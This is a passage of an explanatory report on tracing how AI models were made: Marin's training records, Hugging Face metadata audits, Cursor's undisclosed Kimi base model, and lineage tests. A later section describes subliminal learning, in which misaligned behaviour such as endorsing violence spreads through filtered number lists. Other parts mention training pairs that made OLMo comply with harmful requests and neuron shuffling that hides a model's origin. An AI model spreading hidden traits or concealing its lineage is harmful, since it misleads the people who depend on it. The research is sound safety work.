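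Spikes soon appeared in the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Marin's team asked for opinions in public. Some people thought the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes were acceptable. At about 56,400 steps, the team lowered the maximum size of the gradient from 1.0 to 0.2, but the spikes continued. At about 72,200 steps, it began trimming any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average, then accidentally switched this off for a few thousand steps. It also tried skipping unusually large updates, a method that OLMo's developers had used. These measures softened the spikes but didn't remove them.

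By step 80,000 the loss spikes were unavoidable. The team went back to its last good checkpoint and rebuilt the optimizer's record of past updates, which helped for a few thousand steps. It then tried a different optimizer, but after a while the loss started to climb.

Issue 1395 records the change that worked. Marin moved the weights from step 80,000 into the Qwen3 architecture, keeping the same dimensions but adding QK-Norm. The loss jumped once, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and had no more spikes. Marin also restarted the gradual warmup of the learning rate, so QK-Norm wasn't the only difference. But the two earlier rescue attempts had failed without QK-Norm, so it is the most likely explanation. Marin doesn't conclude that QK-Norm is always necessary, since Meta seems to have trained much larger models without it.

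Marin switched to QK-Norm after about 2.7 trillion of the model's 6.4 trillion training tokens, or 42 percent, but the final model's file looks like that of a model that always had it. Training the final architecture from the first step would be a different and probably better recipe. Repeating Marin's run would instead mean starting with the less stable design and copying a temporary change in batch size that Marin made because it had lost some of its borrowed chips.

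The finished model averaged 65.2 percent over 19 tests, compared with 63.2 for OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model and 68.1 for Qwen 2.5's. Nobody knows how much QK-Norm contributed to that average, because the version without it did not finish training. Marin kept a form of QK-Norm in the 535-billion-parameter model.

The retrospective also covers two mistakes in the last stage of training. Marin had accidentally trained on questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. This lowered the model's score to about 22 points below that of the weakest comparison model. The standard test includes calculation tags that were missing from the training copy, so the model assigned them a low probability. Marin had changed its code to exclude the file of test questions, but the cluster was still using a copy of the data from before the change. An outsider who read only the code would have concluded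 that the model never saw the test.

The other mistake was in the shuffling of the data. Marin computed the new position of each item x in a dataset of N items as:

new position = (a × x + b) mod N

The formula takes little compute, and anyone with a and b can work out the exact order of the training data. But if a is 1, for example, the formula only moves the starting point and leaves the items in their original order. A very small or very large a causes a similar problem, and the Marin team suspected that its batches contained too much related text. The team went back to step 160,000, changed the shuffle and replaced the mathematics data. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1 percent. Because the team made both changes at once, it isn't clear how much each one helped.

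### Automatic provenance capture

A log of the files a run actually reads could have exposed the GSM8K problem sooner. Automatic provenance tools make such logs. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes one such tool, yProv4ML.

1. The developer adds logging commands to the training script, much like the commands for MLflow.
2. The library files each run under an experiment and divides it into stages, such as training, validation and testing. It splits training and validation further into epochs.
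3. Within the run, it collects parameters, which have one value (the learning rate, for example), metrics, which change as the run proceeds (the loss or the power consumption), and artifacts, which are files such as source code and checkpoints.
4. It writes all this to a file in PROV-JSON, a standard format, with labelled links between the items. One link says that the run "used" a dataset, and another says that a checkpoint "wasGeneratedBy" the run.
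5. The developer opens the file in a viewer or loads it into a database, and can compare it with files from other runs.

If Marin had used yProv4ML for the switch to QK-Norm, the file could have recorded that a run used the checkpoint from step 80,000, listed QK-Norm among its parameters, and shown that the run generated the later checkpoints. That might be enough to repeat the switch. The file would not include the advice Marin received, the team's overconfidence after its 8-billion-parameter model, or its belief that the fault lay in the architecture. Padovani and colleagues plan to save the commands a developer types and the changes to the code between runs, which would catch more of the improvised steps, but developers would still have to write down their reasons.

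The tool also can't recover history from before the run. If a buyer fine-tunes a downloaded model, the file can list that model as an input, but the data and decisions behind it are still with the vendor.

These files are hard to read, so *Workflow Cards* (2026) condenses them into a short summary. The summary has a free-text field for anomalies and mid-run decisions, which a person would normally have to fill in. It puts a tilde wherever the software failed to capture a value, which is a good idea because a blank could also mean that the field didn't apply.

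In one test, a language model answered questions about fine-tuning projects from model cards, data cards and workflow cards. Removing the workflow card cut the average score from 0.611 to 0.265. But another model had invented the details of the runs, so the drop mostly shows that the other cards have no place for such information. In a second test, which used real records from a climate-forecasting project, the summaries nearly doubled the quality of the answers compared with having language models query the records themselves.

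### What outsiders have done with the records

Researchers outside Ai2 have often used OLMo's records, mostly to study how a model learned something. The work closest to reproduction is by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to Ai2, Goodfire changed parts of OLMo 3's fine-tuning and compared the results with Ai2's official checkpoints. The fine-tuning stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers had made the model more capable in general but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as fiction.

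Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. It then tested changes to the data that might fix this without losing the other improvements. It could do this only because Ai2 had published the individual pairs. Goodfire also found a change that developers would be unlikely to test for, a greater willingness to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Ai2's account, which it has an interest in presenting favorably, gives no figures for how well the fixes worked.

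Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty at Georgia Tech wanted to know where OLMo 3's social reasoning came from. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that they sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion training documents and estimated how much each had influenced the model's answers on four tests. Stories, customer support conversations and other writing about people had an unusually large influence on social reasoning. They then made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, and its social reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This supports the estimates, although unlearning a document is not the same as never training on it.

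Other researchers have relied on the checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 67 checkpoints from OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, and *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) uses 43 from OLMoE, a related model. *Represented but misread* (2026) covers six base models and traces the effects of fine-tuning stage by stage in the three whose developers had released the necessary checkpoints: two OLMo models and the Swiss model Apertus.

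Marin is an outside user of OLMo's records. It copied the dimensions of OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model and tried QK-Norm partly because of reports from OLMo's developers. Marin also received the GSM8K questions in a dataset from the OLMo project.

In these projects, outsiders got new results from the records without needing to retrain an OLMo model from scratch. The projects therefore don't establish that a complete retraining would match the original.

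### Costs and objections

Keeping a public record takes staff time, but it is hard to tell how much, because the people who documented the Marin models also trained them. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) says that one person kept that run going on most days. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) says that one full-time person turned out not to be enough for such a run, and that the team has since grown to ten. Padovani and colleagues consider the extra work of adding provenance tools significant, and note that developers may not see an immediate benefit.

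Publishing its decisions probably takes Marin less extra work than these figures suggest, since its issues are also the team's working notes. Marin also gets help in return, such as the tip about skipping large updates. Feuer (2026) says in *Post-Training in the Open* that everything needed to reproduce Marin's 67-billion-parameter model is public on GitHub and the chat service Discord. That's admirable, but an outsider has to piece it together. Open Athena now suggests that newcomers start with a tool that answers questions from Marin's records.

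Publishing training data also carries legal risk, because copyright holders can check whether their work is in it. The RedPajama team had to withdraw its books for this reason. Marin responds to this risk by using permissively licensed data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a public registry of 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the text comes from a few other labs, so Marin still depends on how carefully those labs collected it. A dataset's permissive licence also doesn't necessarily cover the rights to every page in it.

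The policy limits what Marin can train on. Feuer says that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public, and that some other new labs buy closed datasets from brokers. Marin chose not to buy such data. Marin estimates that its 67-billion-parameter model is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The shortage of data may explain some of that gap, though Marin also has a small team and donated computing.

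Another objection is that a full record could help people build harmful models. Goodfire's findings, for instance, suggest what kind of training examples make a model less likely to refuse. But the same published examples let Goodfire look for a fix, and anyone with a model's weights can already fine-tune it to refuse less. Once the weights are public, the training record probably adds little risk for models as small as Olmicro. The objection is stronger for models near the frontier, but even there a developer can publish the record and restrict the weights. Meta did this with OPT-175B when it published the logbook to everyone but gave researchers the largest model only on request.

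Recht (2026) replies to such worries more broadly in *The World Is Something We Make*, arguing that open code, shared tasks and shared benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning for decades and made reasonable auditing possible. This is a good argument for openness in research, but his examples, such as image classification and protein structure prediction, have less potential for misuse than a frontier language model.

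Publishing a complete recipe is useful even when almost nobody can afford to follow it, because most uses of it take much less computing than a full rerun. Goodfire worked on OLMo 3's fine-tuning without repeating its pretraining, and anyone can learn from Marin's shuffling mistake by reading about it. By contrast, Marin planned about 80 days on 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for its 535-billion-parameter model, or roughly 61,000 chip-days. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro takes about eight GPU-days, which many university labs could manage, but success with a small model doesn't prove that the record of a large one is complete.

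## Hugging Face: how often a model names its base model and data

Unlike Ai2 and Marin, most people who upload a model to Hugging Face, the largest public model library, have not committed to publishing how they made it. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) counted 2.9 million public models on the site. Each uploader decides how to document their model. Hugging Face provides places for the information but does little to make uploaders fill them in.

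Many of these models descend from others on the site. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. If one model in such a line doesn't name its base model, that can prevent an outsider from tracing the line any further back.

### How a page declares a model's origins

A model's page on Hugging Face displays its README file, which is also the model card. At the top of the file, the uploader can add a block of labelled entries for software to read. The "base_model" entry holds the name of the base model, "datasets" holds the names of the training datasets, and "license" holds a short code such as "apache-2.0". The site turns these entries into searchable tags. A tag that begins with "base_model:finetune:" links a fine-tuned model to its base model, and similar tags do the same for models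 made by compressing a base model, merging it with another model or extending it with a small add-on called an adapter.

Below the block, uploaders can write whatever they like. Some name the parent there but leave its entry in the block blank, so a program that reads only tags would miss it. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67 percent of the 1.86 million models they studied. The median card was about 240 words long. A child model's card tends to be shorter than its parent's and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

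A completed entry can still fail to identify the dataset. The most common dataset name in Laufer's data is "imagefolder", Hugging Face's generic tool for loading a folder of pictures, so a reader can't tell which pictures the developer used.

### The licence audit

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined the entries for all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Of these entries, 29.6 percent named a base model and 7.1 percent named a training dataset.

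Some of the 70 percent of models that named no base model had none, because their developers trained them from scratch, but the entries alone don't show how many. The figure for data is more worrying, because almost every model learned from data at some point. But a compressed copy involves no new training, and its uploader may have assumed that readers would look at the original's page. The library is also full of experiments that hardly anyone uses, and fewer than 8 percent of the models had received even one "like".

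Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset names from models with at least one like and from those models' ancestors. They could match only 10,193 of the names to a dataset on the site, partly because uploaders often left out the name of the organisation that owned the dataset.

The audit's main subject was licences. Jewitt and colleagues assembled 124,278 chains that run from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application on GitHub that loads the model. They looked most closely at chains in which all three carried a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). These licences let anyone reuse a work, but people who redistribute it must include the licence text and the copyright notice. Only 2.3 percent of the datasets and 3.2 percent of the models included both, compared with 74.2 percent of the applications. Jewitt and colleagues think the design of the two sites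 explains much of this. GitHub shows a project as a list of files, and developers expect to see one called LICENSE, while uploaders to Hugging Face enter the licence on a card.

Notices were also often missing further down the chain. Where a dataset included both the text and a notice, the models trained on it included the same notice in 16 of 58 cases. Applications included their model's notice in 121 of 2,104 cases.

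Jewitt and colleagues, who note that they aren't lawyers, warn that people who rely on these labels may lack permission to use the work. That may overstate the risk, because anyone can look up the text that "apache-2.0" refers to. The team also found the applications by searching for Python code that loads a model by name, and an application that downloads the model from Hugging Face when it runs may never redistribute a copy. The missing copyright holder is a bigger problem, because the label doesn't identify the holder and the uploader isn't always the creator.

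The licence label may also be wrong. According to Laufer and colleagues, licences tend to become more permissive as models are derived from earlier ones, for example changing from Llama 3's licence to Apache 2.0, and sometimes depart from the parent model's terms. A buyer who reads only the final model's page could therefore misjudge what the licence allows.

### Why some fields score exactly zero

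To focus on models that people use, Erfan and colleagues took 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They ran each through a generator from OWASP, a software-security organisation. The generator produces an AI bill of materials from a model's public page and files.

| Information | Share of inventories that contain it (percent) |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1 |
| Datasets | 39.4 |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.4 |
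| Technical limitations | 16.7 |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5 |
| Safety risks | 9.8 |
| Intended use | 0 |
| Ethical considerations | 0 |
| Test metrics | 0 |

Datasets appear far more often here than in the licence audit, probably because models that people download have better pages. The results have no row for the base model, so they don't show whether popular models' pages are also more likely to name it.

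The zeros probably don't reflect what is on the pages. Intended use has been a standard part of model cards since Mitchell and colleagues proposed them, and the page for Google's widely used BERT model has a section on it, so the true figure for intended use isn't zero. Nearly every inventory also has something in its description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions are more than placeholder text. Given the typical length of a card, it is unlikely that so few developers had described their models.

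So the generator is almost certainly responsible for the zero on intended use, and probably for the others. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its limits may affect which fields appear, but they count the empty fields as gaps in documentation. They checked 100 inventories against the generator's own score reports, which would not reveal information that the generator had failed to read. Comparing the inventories with the original pages would have been a better check. Finding out whether the generator skips these sections or fails to recognise their headings would require inspecting its code.

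The other figures may also be inaccurate, because the generator could miss a limitation that a developer described in ordinary prose, or count a heading with nothing useful under it. A blank field in an automatically generated inventory is a reason for the buyer to read the model's page.

### What producers and users say

Tags and inventories can't show why developers leave things out. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 producers, who publish language models on Hugging Face, and 95 users, whose software on GitHub loads models from the site. In April and May 2026, they emailed invitations to addresses listed on public GitHub profiles, first to a random sample and then to people active in the previous six months. About 7 percent of the invited producers and 5 percent of the invited users responded. People who care about documentation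 were probably more likely to respond.

Producers cared more than users did about disclosure of the base model. When choosing a model, 48.8 percent of producers considered it critical, compared with 25.0 percent of users. These percentages fit about 20 of 41 producers and 18 of 72 users, so some participants seem to have skipped the question, and the size of the gap is uncertain. A gap is plausible, though, because many producers adapt other people's models and have to worry about what they inherit, while users mostly want a model that works. The users' most common concern was that a model would not perform as claimed, which 42 percent put among their top three risks, while only 6 percent chose undocumented parent models.

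When looking for a model's history, 45 percent of users found undocumented base models an obstacle. Fewer than a third of either group had traced a model beyond its immediate parent.

Only 22 percent of producers reported complete documentation for more than 80 percent of their models. Nearly two-thirds said time pressure often or always got in the way, and about 40 percent cited the difficulty of capturing every technical detail. Far fewer, about one in ten, said the details of a base model were often or always proprietary. These results are encouraging because software could fill in some entries when a developer uploads a model. However, these producers publish their models openly, and a commercial vendor may have more to keep secret.

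Ajibode and colleagues also argue that producers and users expect to find information in different places. For example, 65 percent of producers put test results in the README, while 38 percent of users look for them in the model card. The README and the model card are the same file on Hugging Face, so some of this disagreement may only be about what to call it. The difference is clearer for training settings, which most producers put in the README and 42 percent of users expect in a configuration file.

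When information is missing, users search GitHub, research papers and discussion boards, run small tests, or choose another model. One user wrote, "If the uncertainty remains, I avoid using the model for production-like reuse". These are sensible ways to decide whether a model is good enough, though a small test won't reveal how the developer made the model.

The groups also wanted different remedies. Users favoured a compulsory card template and a requirement to declare parent models, while producers favoured standard names and version numbers. No producer suggested inventory generators, and one compared tracking every data source and library to counting grains of sand on a beach.

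### Recovering a missing base model

Software may be able to fill in the entries that uploaders leave blank. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, tried this on HuggingBench, a set of tests built from Hugging Face's public pages. One test has 2,055 cases, mostly fine-tuned models, in which a program has to identify the parent. The cards in HuggingBench lack the block of labelled entries, so the program can't copy the answer.

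Podstawski's simplest method lists the model names in the card's text and picks the first one as the parent. It was right in 54.2 percent of cases. The parent was somewhere on the list in 54.3 percent, so when a card named the parent, that name almost always came first.

An older method, TransE, ignores the text and uses the known links among models, datasets, papers and people. It gives each item a position, which is a list of numbers, and gives each type of link a displacement. Training adjusts these numbers so that, for known pairs:

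position of child + displacement for "fine-tuned from" ≈ position of parent

To find an unknown parent, the program adds the displacement to the child's position and ranks the other items by how close they are to the result. TransE put the right parent first in 44.2 percent of cases.

The best approach ranked the names from the card first, then ranked everything else with TransE. Podstawski measured this with the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right answer is first, 1/2 when second, 1/3 when third, and so on. The card alone scored 0.542, TransE 0.549, and the combination 0.831. The large improvement means that the links often help where the card does not name the parent.

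These results are probably too optimistic for the pages that most need help. Every test case has a known parent, because otherwise we couldn't check the answer. Uploaders who leave the entry blank may also be less likely to mention the parent in the text.

The configuration file that many models need in order to load is another source of evidence. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) uses it to predict missing entries for language models. The classifiers use the page's tags and which settings appear in the file, but not the values of those settings. For example, quantization settings suggest that someone has compressed the model by storing its weights less precisely. The method predicted the model's type with 97.7 percent accuracy and its task with 91.3 percent accuracy.

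It also predicts how a developer derived a model and which licence applies, but not the parent's name. A predicted licence is of limited use, because correctly guessing what an uploader would have chosen doesn't give anyone permission. The configuration file sometimes contains the parent's name. For example, the file for a chatbot called rockchatbot includes "microsoft/DialoGPT-small". But this value often changes automatically when a developer saves or uploads a model. If the public pages don't identify the parent, tests on the model's weights or outputs sometimes can.

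Lineage records can also become wrong after collection. HuggingBench supplies four collections of background facts for another of its tests, recommending models to people. In three of them, the identification numbers did not match those in the main files, so programs that relied on the numbers matched SmolLM2, a small language model, with facts about an unrelated web application. Each collection passed 34 automatic checks because its files were valid on their own. Podstawski caught the error by comparing names, and anyone who combines inventories from several vendors could do the same.

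### How software projects record the models they use

Developers who build software on these models also have records to keep. A Python project usually lists the code libraries it uses in a file such as requirements.txt, often with version numbers. Models have no equally common list, so Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, had to search projects' code for the commands that load a model. They compared successive releases of 310 open-source projects to see what changed.

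| | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Releases with at least one change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Additions, as a share of changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacements | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Version updates | Not counted | 38.9% |
| Changes that developers documented | 37.9% | 66.7% |
| Changes with a stated reason | 23.0% | 14.3% |

The last two figures for libraries come from a sample of 420 changes. Developers documented model changes less often than library changes but explained them more often. They documented replacements of one model with another most often, at 75 percent, but documented only 17 percent of removals. They usually put the explanation in a note attached to the code change. Release notes made up only 17 percent of the documents that mentioned a model change, so a customer who reads only the release notes would miss most model changes.

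Projects also accumulate models. Among projects that ended up with more models than they started with, the typical one doubled its number. Not all of these models are used to serve the customer. About a third of the changes with a stated reason involved testing, such as adding a small model to check that the software still runs. An inventory that lists every model in the code should therefore include each one's purpose.

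The table has no figure for updates to a model that keeps the same name, and these are easy to miss. Hugging Face's usual loading command fetches the latest files under a model's name unless the developer specifies a revision. If the uploader replaces the weights, a new installation can get a different model even though the project's code hasn't changed. Developers can avoid this by adding the revision's identifier to the command, and they can keep their own copy of the files in case the page disappears.

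## Composer 2: a product that did not name its base model

Fewer than a third of the entries on Hugging Face name a base model, but readers can often download the files and look for clues, which customers of a finished product usually can't do. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, launched its own coding model, Composer 2, on March 19, 2026. Cursor had made it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but did not mention Kimi in the launch post.

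### From launch to disclosure

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* gives prices, test scores and a short account of the training. It credits the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run", followed by reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large amount of text, so a reader could infer that Composer 2 started from an earlier model, but not who developed that model.

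A developer who posts on X as Fynn found out within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a debug proxy, a program that relays requests and lets the user read them. One request contained the identifier "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Anysphere is the company behind Cursor, and "k2p5-rl" evidently stands for K2.5 with reinforcement learning. Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 too. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees with the discovery instead, but VentureBeat's account is probably more reliable because it gives the method and the exact identifier.

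An identifier can be out of date or wrong, so the companies' confirmations were much better evidence. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the connection the same day. On March 20, Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a host, under "an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to do better with the next model.

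Later in March, Cursor published the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which names Kimi K2.5 and explains why Cursor chose it. Rush thanks the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*. The launch post now mentions the report, but in early April the post itself still didn't name Kimi.

Sanger kept the promise when Composer 2.5 came out on May 18. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* stated near the top that both models start from Kimi K2.5, and the user forum announcement, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, listed this among the main points.

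### Cursor's account of its own work

Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) and VentureBeat. The Decoder instead reports a quarter of the "pretraining", which would be a different claim. It is also unclear whether the quarter includes all the training behind the base model. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), says that K2.5 was made by continuing to pretrain an earlier Kimi model on about 15 trillion tokens. Including that earlier model's training would make the base's contribution considerably larger.

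*Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share of the computing used to train Composer 2.5 at 85 percent. If this figure and the one for Composer 2 count the base in the same way, Cursor's training used about 5.7 times as much computing as the base's, up from 3 times for Composer 2.

Neither share shows how much of the base model's behaviour remains, because computing is a measure of effort and a model can keep old behaviour through a great deal of further training. Test scores are more informative. In Cursor's own tests, K2.5 scored 36.0 percent on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's engineers, and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of bug fixes in several programming languages, it rose from 65.1 to 73.7, but Moonshot reports 73.0 for K2.5 in its own setup,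 so most of that gain may come from differences in setup. Cursor also trained Composer 2 in the same software environment it used for testing, which probably raised its scores.

Even so, Composer 2 is clearly more than a renamed Kimi. Cursor could have published this comparison at launch, and it would have made the company's work look good. Instead, customers could compare Composer 2 with earlier Composers and with rivals, but not with the free model it was built on.

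The technical report also contains something close to a decision record for the choice of base model. Cursor compared three open models on its own tests.

| Candidate | Coding knowledge (percent, higher is better) | Error in tracking file edits (lower is better) | Error in predicting Cursor's code (millions, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2 | 86 | 13.81 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9 | 66 | 11.75 |
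| GLM-5 | 79.2 | 92 | 14.11 |

DeepSeek V3.2 won two of the three comparisons. Cursor says it picked Kimi for its generally strong performance and its efficiency on Cursor's infrastructure, but doesn't explain how it weighed these against DeepSeek's lead. It says it ignored tests of agent work at this stage because reinforcement learning can change those abilities drastically. The report also says that Cursor tried leaving overlong answers out of the calculation and rejected the change. The same change had given the ByteDance team 6 points in its attempt to match DeepSeek, but Cursor saw no benefit in small trials.

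This is far more than most vendors publish about a commercial model, but it is not enough to repeat the work. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the added pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed for Composer 2.5, and Cursor offers the model only through its own product. The European Open Source AI Index's entry for the base model, *Kimi K2.5*, finds that Moonshot released the final weights but no training code. An outsider who knows which base model Cursor used can at least download K2.5, test it directly and read its documentation.

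Cursor's reason for leaving out the name is unknown. The Decoder suspects that Cursor did not want to admit it couldn't build a frontier model alone, and VentureBeat suggests that using a Chinese base model was also politically awkward. Both explanations are plausible, but neither outlet has evidence of intent, and a busy launch team may have omitted the name by mistake. Cursor may not need an outside base model for much longer, because it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026).

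### What buyers could not check without the name

The licence is the most concrete problem. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for the earlier Kimi K2, adds one duty to a standard permissive licence. A commercial product that uses the model, or "any derivative works thereof", must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The licence for K2.5 has the same clause with the newer name.

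Cursor's revenue was reportedly running at $2 billion a year in February 2026, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold. On a plain reading, Cursor should have displayed the name, and VentureBeat suggests that it may not have been meeting the requirement. But the partnership through Fireworks that Moonshot described could have its own terms, which might replace the public licence. Nobody has published such terms, so outsiders can't tell which ones applied, though Moonshot's approval makes a dispute unlikely.

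A programmer who only uses Cursor to write code probably has no duty under this clause, because the programmer's product doesn't contain the model. But a company that obtained a Kimi derivative from a vendor and built it into a product with large revenues could be subject to the display requirement without knowing it.

Licence terms can differ between versions in the same model family, so the exact version matters too. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that the licence for Kimi K3, released in July, goes further than K2.5's. It requires a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over twelve months. A vendor that moved a product from K2.5 to K3 could therefore take on a new obligation without changing anything a customer would notice.

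Some government and corporate buyers also have policies on a model's country of origin. Moonshot is Chinese, and its investors include Alibaba and Tencent. A buyer with such a policy could not have applied it to Composer 2 on launch day, and might have wrongly assumed that a San Francisco company's model had an American base. A model's origin doesn't determine where customers' data goes, so a buyer needs to know both who trained the base and who operates the servers. Running downloaded weights doesn't send a customer's code back to the company that made them, and Cursor describes running the model during training on clusters in the United States and Europe.

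Finally, the base model's name lets a buyer look up problems that other people have found. In a small example from the K2.5 model card, Moonshot removed a default system prompt on January 29, 2026, because it could cause "unexpected behaviours", and corrected a wrong marker in the template that formats conversations. Cursor may never have used either, but a customer who saw odd behaviour in Composer 2 would have had no reason to read that changelog or any safety test of Kimi.

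### Subliminal learning and inherited behaviour

A derived model starts with its base's weights, so it may well keep some of the base's behaviour. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious way for behaviour to spread between models with the same base.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers instructed a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, the "teacher", to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards, although the training data contained only numbers. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the owl instruction showed no such increase.

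The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave in unrelated conversations. They had the fine-tuned model generate numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers, such as endorsing violence, to nearly 10 percent of open-ended questions. The original model never gave such answers, and students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1 percent of the time.

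The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. For instance, numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not pass its preference to Qwen2.5-7B. The effect did occur between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently began from the same initial weights. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message about owls, since any capable model should have been able to pick one up.

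Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason, which is easiest to see for one small training step. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the training inputs change when its weights change. If the teacher's weights have moved slightly from the common starting point, its outputs have moved by J times that change. A student that takes one step towards those outputs, with step size η, changes as follows:

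student's change = η × JᵀJ × teacher's change

Multiplying the two changes together gives:

teacher's change · student's change = η × |J × teacher's change|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves in a direction opposed to the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about. It usually moves at least partly in the same direction and picks up some of what the teacher had learned. If the two models start from different weights, the same weights serve different functions in each, and the argument fails. Real fine-tuning takes many steps and learns from sampled text, so the proof explains the experiments but doesn't guarantee the result in every case.

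This matters for Composer 2 if a company trains another model on its output. Even if the company first removes everything objectionable from that output, unwanted traits might still get through if its own model also descends from K2.5. The risk seems much lower if its model has an unrelated base. Without the name of Composer 2's base model, the company can't tell which case applies. No one has shown that Composer 2 passes on anything harmful, and the researchers deliberately planted the traits they studied.

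It is also a reason to ask which models generated a vendor's training data. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor did not disclose which model generated them. In the experiments, student models imitated a teacher's answers, so it isn't clear that the results apply to tasks a model solves by trial and error.

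### Testing lineage by comparing weights

Fynn needed a lapse by Cursor to find the base model, but statistical tests can sometimes identify a base without such a lapse. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use the weights of two models to test whether the developers trained them from separate random starting points.

The test relies on a model's internal units, or neurons, having no natural order. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves the outputs unchanged. Neuron 17 in one model therefore has no special relation to neuron 17 in a model trained from a separate random start, whereas neuron 17 in a fine-tuned copy still recognisably corresponds to neuron 17 in its parent.

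1. The tester measures how similar the two models' weights are, neuron by neuron, in their existing order.
2. The tester makes many copies of the first model with the neurons shuffled, and measures how similar each copy is to the second model.
3. If the models are independent, the original order is just one more shuffle and should not stand out.
4. The tester computes the probability of a result at least this extreme for independent models:

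p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (1 + number of shuffled copies)

If none of 99 shuffled copies is as similar as the original, p is 1/100. A tester who declares two models related whenever p is 0.01 or less will wrongly link independent models at most 1 percent of the time. This holds even if both developers used identical training data, which matters because many language models are trained on much the same web pages. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

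The guarantee holds only if the two models have the same architecture and nobody has reordered their neurons. A developer could hide a model's origin from the basic test by shuffling its neurons, which doesn't affect its performance. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test for models whose layers compute two signals for each neuron. The tester pairs up the neurons of the two models by the first signal, then by the second. The two pairings agree if the models are related, even after shuffling, and are independent if they are not. This test can also be used when the architecture has changed, and it can identify which layers two models share, but its error rate is supported by experiments rather than an exact guarantee.

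Both versions show only that two models are related. They don't show whether one was derived from the other, which came first, or whether both were derived from a third, so the tester also needs dates or other records. Neither version would normally detect a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, because the two share no weights.

### Testing lineage by comparing outputs

Ordinary customers can't get Composer 2's weights. For such cases, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) proposes a test that needs only a model's answers.

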